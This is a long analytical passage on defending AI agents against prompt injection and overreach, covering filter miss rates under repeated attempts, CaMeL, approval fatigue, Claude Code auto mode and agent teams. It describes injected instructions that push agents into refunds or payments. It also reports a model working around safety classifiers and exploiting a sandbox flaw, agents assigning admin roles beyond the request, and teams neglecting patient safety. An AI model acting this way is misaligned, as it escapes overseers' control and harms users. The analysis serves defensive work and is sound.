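The shop owner could apply the same principle with 50 refund cases of her own, each with a written rule and a correct outcome. She would keep them from the vendor and run them whenever the agent changes. If failures rise from two to twelve, she has good reason to reject the update. If they stay at two, she still doesn't know how the agent would handle someone who rewords a fraudulent request after every refusal, because her 50 cases never change.

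## Prompt-injection filters against repeated attempts

Prompt-injection filters are model-based guardrails that check the text an agent is about to read for hidden instructions. The protection a filter gives depends heavily on how many times an attacker can reword an instruction and try again, though a vendor may sum it up in a single percentage.

### How a filter classifies what an agent reads

Suppose the shop's agent looks up an order whose record includes a delivery note. The framework sends the note to the filter before adding it to the text the agent's model reads. The filter is a model trained on examples labelled "harmless" or "injection", and it scores how closely the note resembles the injections. If the score is above the developer's chosen threshold, the framework can remove the note, stop the task or alert a member of staff.

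Lowering a filter's threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless text. If only ten of 10,000 notes contain injections, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about ten false alarms for each injection, and staff will want a higher threshold. Anthropic faced a similar choice with the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless requests (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

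A filter often cannot identify a prompt injection from its wording alone. "Please cancel the second kettle" is an ordinary request in a customer's message but suspicious on a courier's tracking page, because only the customer has the right to instruct the agent. The filter may receive only the text, without its source. The agent's own model has the same difficulty. Anthropic wrote in its submission to NIST that an agent has "no reliable way to distinguish legitimate tool output from injected instructions".

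A filter can also miss text that causes harm only later. Many agents save notes for future tasks, and an agent may save a misleading statement that looked harmless when the filter cleared it. When the agent acts on the note weeks later, as Anthropic points out, the action looks like normal reasoning from information the agent already trusts.

An injection that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may not follow it. Developers therefore often report an attack success rate, which measures how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate reflects the combined effect of the model and any filters, so it can be much lower than the filter's miss rate.

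### One attempt and a hundred

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

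If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the agent obeys whatever gets through. If the filter let through a tenth as many, the attacker would need about ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which may cost very little if software writes them.

An attacker who tries 100 shops once each has the same 63% chance of at least one success as an attacker who tries one shop 100 times. Attempts can also add up within a single task, since every tool result an agent reads could contain a hidden instruction.

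Real attempts are not independent, so the actual risk can be higher or lower than the formula's result. Suppose a filter misses every injection in 1% of shops, perhaps because their records are in an unusual format, and none in the other 99%. Its average miss rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen shop have a 1% chance of success, the same as one attempt. When some targets are consistently weaker than others, using the average rate in the formula overstates the danger to a typical target.

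Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts and, having learned from them, a 5% chance on each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 95%. The starting figure may also be too low if it comes from a fixed set of old attacks that the filter's developers had already studied. Published defences have often failed when researchers retested them with adaptive attackers, and according to Wallsten and Lam, submissions to NIST cited attack success rates above 90%.

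### Two filters that miss the same cases

An obvious response is to add a second filter. If each filter misses 10% of injections and their errors are independent, both miss only 1% (10% of 10%). If they fail on exactly the same injections, both miss 10%, and the second filter has added nothing. The number that matters is the share of the first filter's misses that the second one also misses:

joint miss rate = first filter's miss rate × share of those misses that the second filter also misses

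If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the second misses half of the attacks that the first misses, their joint miss rate is 5%. If their misses were independent, it would be 1%. The joint rate could also be lower than 1%, and two filters with opposite weaknesses could together miss nothing. A vendor can measure the joint rate by running both filters on the same attacks, so a buyer should ask for that result instead of accepting the product of two separate scores.

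Two filters can fail together because their developers may have trained them on the same public examples or built them on the same model, and because people who design filters tend to think of the same attacks. An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse by looking for attempts that pass both filters. The joint miss rate on ordinary test cases therefore understates how often such an attacker will succeed.

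The same problem affects layers that don't process language. Wallsten and Lam report that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers for isolating agents. Containers on one computer share the kernel, the core of its operating system, so a single flaw there could expose all of them. Virtual machines have separate kernels but still depend on shared software underneath.

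Layers of different kinds are more likely to fail on different cases than layers of the same kind. A filter misses a note because of its wording, while the payment service ignores the wording and compares the amount with a limit. An extra filter can also block more harmless text, which an extra limit may not do. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless text can together block almost 2%, and they block more when their errors overlap less.

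### What developers report

The clearest published comparison of single and repeated attempts is in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as described by VentureBeat. In one test, the agent used a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the additional safeguards.

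The attempts in these results were far from independent. If they had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success each, the cumulative success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt and practically 100% long before the 200th. Some of the agent's tasks evidently resisted everything the attacker tried. Assuming independence also gives the wrong single-attempt rate, because 78.6% after 200 attempts would imply only 0.8% for each one. A buyer therefore needs both measured rates, since neither can be calculated from the other.

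The two rates after 200 attempts equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, the whole benefit of the safeguards came from three of them, and a slightly different choice of scenarios could have changed it considerably.

Later figures are harder to interpret. The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate from Anthropic's June system card for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the result is excellent. If it is the success rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

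In October, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model was 99.99% robust to direct injection, where the attack arrives in the conversation, and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, where it arrives in content that the agent reads. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, says the second figure matters most for agents. Failures were almost 300 times as common with indirect injection (2.87% against 0.01%). If each attempt independently had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether repeated attempts work this way.

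GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, had the same weakness. It rarely failed against attacks typed into the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A high score for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on the same model will resist prompt injection.

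| Model | Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% |
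| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect injection | Unclear | Unclear | 2.87% |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Sol's figure comes from another company's test, which used different attacks and may have defined success differently. Even Anthropic's two coding results are not comparable with each other. Taken at face value, they show Fable 5 doing worse than the older Opus 4.6, but Digital Applied also gives 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was released between the two. Anthropic's test more likely became harder than its models became weaker and then partly recovered.

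Comparisons within one test are safer. Anthropic's September card describes Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The card reports coding, computer use and browsing separately, which is good practice because Opus 4.6's results varied so much between settings. In another part of Anthropic's testing, though, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models seem to be improving, but a shop can't use "more robust" to estimate how many refunds it would lose.

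Anthropic described this measurement gap to NIST. In its own letter to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for repeatable methods and adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments. Even a modest standard would help if it required every developer to report attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, in a named setting, with safeguards on and off.

### A limit that does not depend on the filter

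Many of the companies and researchers who wrote to NIST concluded that an agent should be safe even when an injection gets through. According to Wallsten and Lam's summary, these respondents considered indirect prompt injection the greatest threat and rejected "the model will refuse" as a control. The Boston Consulting Group focused on what a system may execute rather than what a model can generate.

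Wallsten and Lam count the Frontier Model Forum among those who want a layer of fixed rules outside the model, but the Forum's letter is milder than their summary suggests. The Forum calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" and wants fixed controls combined with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", which would include filters. It argues that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and surroundings but were not designed for risks in the model itself. This argument supports using both kinds of defense and does not rule out a hard limit.

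In the worst case, the filter misses the delivery note containing an instruction to refund every earlier purchase, and the shop could lose a month's income, even if refunds can go only to the original cards. Limiting total refunds to $2,000 a day would prevent most of that loss. The filter would still affect how often the shop loses money this way, but the shop could lose no more than $2,000 in a day.

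Besides money, the shop can limit which capabilities an agent combines. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is a rule of thumb for finding the dangerous combinations. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session: reading untrusted content, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and pays out money. The shop could split it into two agents so that the one reading messages has no access to payments, but some information must still pass between them.

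A limit counts as outside the model only if the agent cannot change or avoid it. Anthropic reports that, in very rare cases in its own use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the sandbox incident as low severity and judged that the model used the workarounds to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Even so, these incidents are another reason to keep the refund limit in the payment service, which the agent can't edit.

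### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

A more ambitious design prevents untrusted content from choosing the agent's actions at all. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and other institutions presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It does not try to recognise injections. Suppose Maria, the bookkeeper, asks her agent to pay the invoice that the kettle supplier emailed today:

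1. A planning model sees Maria's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the shop's records and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email has nothing to act with.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It marks the amount as coming from the email and the account number as coming from the shop's records.
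4. Before each tool call, the software applies fixed rules to those labels. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers from the shop's records.

If an attacker puts a new account number in the invoice, the agent does not use it, because the plan takes the number from somewhere else and the rule would block the new one anyway. This holds however many times the attacker rewords the invoice, which is the main difference from a filter. The attacker can still change data that the plan does use, for example by making the amount $4,500 instead of $450, so Maria still needs a spending limit.

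On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Some tasks do not suit a plan written in advance. If Maria asks the agent to "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the email has to determine the actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Someone also has to write the rules, and mistakes in them or in the software that tracks the data would weaken the proof's value in practice.

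CaMeL also protects the person who makes the request, so it helps less when that person is the attacker. Maria is on the shop's side, but the refund agent takes its requests from customers. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle is broken, the planning model will write a plan to refund it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate graphical interfaces. This is difficult because the next click usually depends on what is on the screen, so the planning model writes the whole plan, including alternative branches, before the agent looks at any untrusted screen. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, and misleading content could still influence which planned branch they followed. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 also succeeded most often in graphical interfaces. Isolation therefore causes the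 largest performance loss in the setting where companies have the most reason to use it. An agent that pays invoices through a few well-defined tools can probably use isolation without losing too much performance.

### What filters still contribute

The safeguards on Opus 4.6 lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts by 21.5 percentage points, so they stopped about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is poor protection for a bank account on its own, but it is a useful addition to a spending limit. The safeguards probably help more against attackers who send the same crude injection to thousands of companies, because these attackers do not adapt to any one filter.

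Filters can also help against harms that nobody can write a rule for. For example, an injected note might lead the agent to tell customers that the shop no longer accepts returns. A payment limit would not prevent this, because no money moves, and CaMeL's labels would not show whether the statement is true. A filter might catch the note before the agent reads it.

The shop can also use blocked attempts to limit further ones. If it freezes an account after three blocked messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 3% chance of success before the freeze, instead of 63% over 100 attempts. This works less well when the attacker can open new accounts, and hardly at all when the injection is on a web page whose author is unknown. It can also hurt honest customers, because someone whose normal way of writing triggers the filter once will probably trigger it every time. Three false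 alarms in a row are therefore more likely than the one in a million that a 1% false-alarm rate would imply if each alarm were independent. Staff should look at the messages before the shop closes an account.

The filter's log also helps estimate how often attackers try, which every calculation here had to assume. In March 2026, Anthropic believed that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable systems. A rise in blocked injections could indicate that the change has reached a shop, although the log doesn't include attempts the filter missed.

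## Approval prompts in coding agents

When fixed rules and filters can't determine whether an action is acceptable, developers usually leave the decision to a person. Coding agents have relied heavily on human approval, and much of the evidence on how well it works comes from their use.

Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair the refund page. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer reviews each proposed action and clicks yes or no, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

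Approval prompts often give developers little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that did not explain a command's effects contributed to 31, with some overlap.

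### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, which NIST warned about, is the habit of clicking "allow" without reading after too many requests. Claude Code users were approving 93% of prompts when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if two commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests closely, although a developer may also reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted.

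The August post describes a more direct test, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

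These testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an alternative to prompts the default. Low stakes do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were low throughout. Part of the fall could come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were already clicking fastest at the start.

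Smaller studies also indicate that many people click to get rid of the prompt. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and tired users have even less reason to refuse if doing so only leads to another prompt.

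Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, and it is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions. A model-based guardrail, which Anthropic calls a classifier, replaces most of the clicking. As Anthropic describes it, the process works like this:

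1. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as searching files. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review them in the project's version history.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It compares each one with what the user asked for and with more than 20 rules about actions to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or disabling logs.
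3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A separate filter looks for prompt injection in what the agent reads. Rules the user or company has written to forbid an action still apply in every mode.

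The classifier mainly targets agents that do too much while trying to help. At Anthropic, for instance, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to assign a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic published the first three results below in March and Anthropic's August post added the other two:

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
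| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not stated | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |

The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

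The fall in the miss rate from 17% to 11% does not show that the classifier improved, because the commands in the tester study were more obviously dangerous. The August post also has no new false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't tell whether a lower miss rate meant more blocked work. In a prompt-injection test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks off, so the test provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds.

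### Twenty dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The table uses the March rates for auto mode and the tester study's rates for people. The attentive reviewer is hypothetical.

| Who checks | Dangerous actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 |
| A person who catches 5%, as testers did after 50 prompts | 19 | Unknown |
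| A person who catches 13.6%, the testers' average | 17.3 | Unknown |
| Auto mode | 3.4 | 40 |
| An attentive person who catches 95% | 1 | Unknown |

Auto mode would let through between three and four dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. Around 70% of its blocks would be mistakes. Most of these mistakes would lead only to a retry, because the agent receives the block and usually finds another way. A person who received that many false warnings might start ignoring them.

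Whether 3.4 is a good result depends on what the developer would do otherwise. For someone who skips all checks, auto mode stops 16 or 17 dangerous actions that would have gone ahead. The software company Gusto adopted it because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping checks. Auto mode stops about 14 more dangerous actions than a typical tester does. It is worse than an attentive reviewer, and Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

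Few people can review approval prompts carefully for long. Reading 10,000 prompts at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. Careful review is more realistic for a short list of important decisions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Keeping a tired person as a second check would add very little. In the tester study, auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers approved 110 of those. Requiring both to approve a command would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

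### Looking without finding the fault

Automation bias, which overseers should be aware of under the EU AI Act, is closely related to complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it usually works. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on both found that complacency is a matter of attention, because people look less at what a machine is already handling. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong.

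In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people supervising a coding agent. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied automated checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check of their own beyond the one that had passed, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again.

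Participants often ran the wrong check. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they overlooked what the evidence meant.

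The experiment offers some support for telling people about their mistakes. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people.

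Expertise may not protect people from a coding agent's influence on matters of judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. A coin flip determined which of two defensible choices the agent would favour. Participants followed the agent on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance, and only 15% mentioned it when they explained their choices. The trial measured influence rather than error, since neither choice was wrong, but a reviewer influenced in this way is not giving an independent opinion when they approve the agent's work.

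### Agents that check each other

Some companies divide work among several agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that such teams can behave less ethically than a single agent, even though their members could in principle catch one another's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

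In the researchers' main test, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases among the test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit. In some runs one agent did everything, while in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

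With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with the other two models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Together, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

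That figure does not prove causation, because another model identified the behaviours from transcripts and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, and the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of them Claude models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer agent that it was responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although the results were uneven on two models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

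Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help when others could. The resemblance may be superficial. The agents mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, as developers usually want, whereas Anthropic's testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated. Auto mode's block rate did not fall during long sessions.

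Naming a responsible person may also help less with humans. A person at an approval prompt is already solely responsible for the answer, yet the testers still missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The safety lead had a bigger job, because it had to make the whole system safe and could fix any problem it found. A company could give an employee a similar job, but these experiments did not test that.

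### Whether automated checks make people careless

The claim that automated checks make people careless combines two claims, that people check less because an automated check is present and that more harm results. The second does not follow from the first if the automated check catches more than the people did.

The tester study does not support the first claim, because repeated prompts were enough to make people miss most of the dangerous commands, even with no classifier in place. The Python experiment cannot settle the question either. One participant said that when the tests and supplied checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But everyone in the study had those checks, so nobody knows how the participants would have done without them.

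*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

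| Group | Participants | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions carried out per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Model screened first | 44 | 46% | 3.2 |
| Wrote own rules | 35 | 67% | 4.2 |

The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance. If screening made people careless, the effect in this study was modest. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more careful either, although the session may have been too short for fatigue to matter much.

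The third group's result is more worrying. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. The result could also be because this group was asked only about actions its own rules covered, or because some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. The extra actions were fairly mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, so more overreach did not necessarily mean much more harm.

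Fewer approvals can also mean that people supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Counting approval clicks would make them look less careful, even if they were watching the work as a whole.

The best real-world evidence on total harm favours auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not totals.

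The number of dangerous actions that get through also depends on how much the agents do. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. People therefore have fewer occasions to notice a problem, though Claude does not necessarily take nine times as many actions. If auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions and a typical user misses 86%, the agent would have to attempt about five times as many in auto mode before more got through than with user approval. Auto mode users on business plans completed about 25% more code changes. If dangerous attempts rise in proportion, that increase is far below the threshold.

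A careful developer who catches 95% of dangerous actions herself lets one in 20 through. If she stops reading because auto mode is on, 3.4 in 20 get through, so adding a working safeguard has more than tripled the number. This can happen to anyone who catches more than auto mode's 83% unaided. The available studies suggest that few people catch that many on routine prompts, but those who do may be the ones looking after the most important systems.

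These comparisons count only the actions that get past a check. Nobody appears to have measured whether developers who trust auto mode also loosen their sandboxes or give agents broader credentials, which would make each missed action more damaging.
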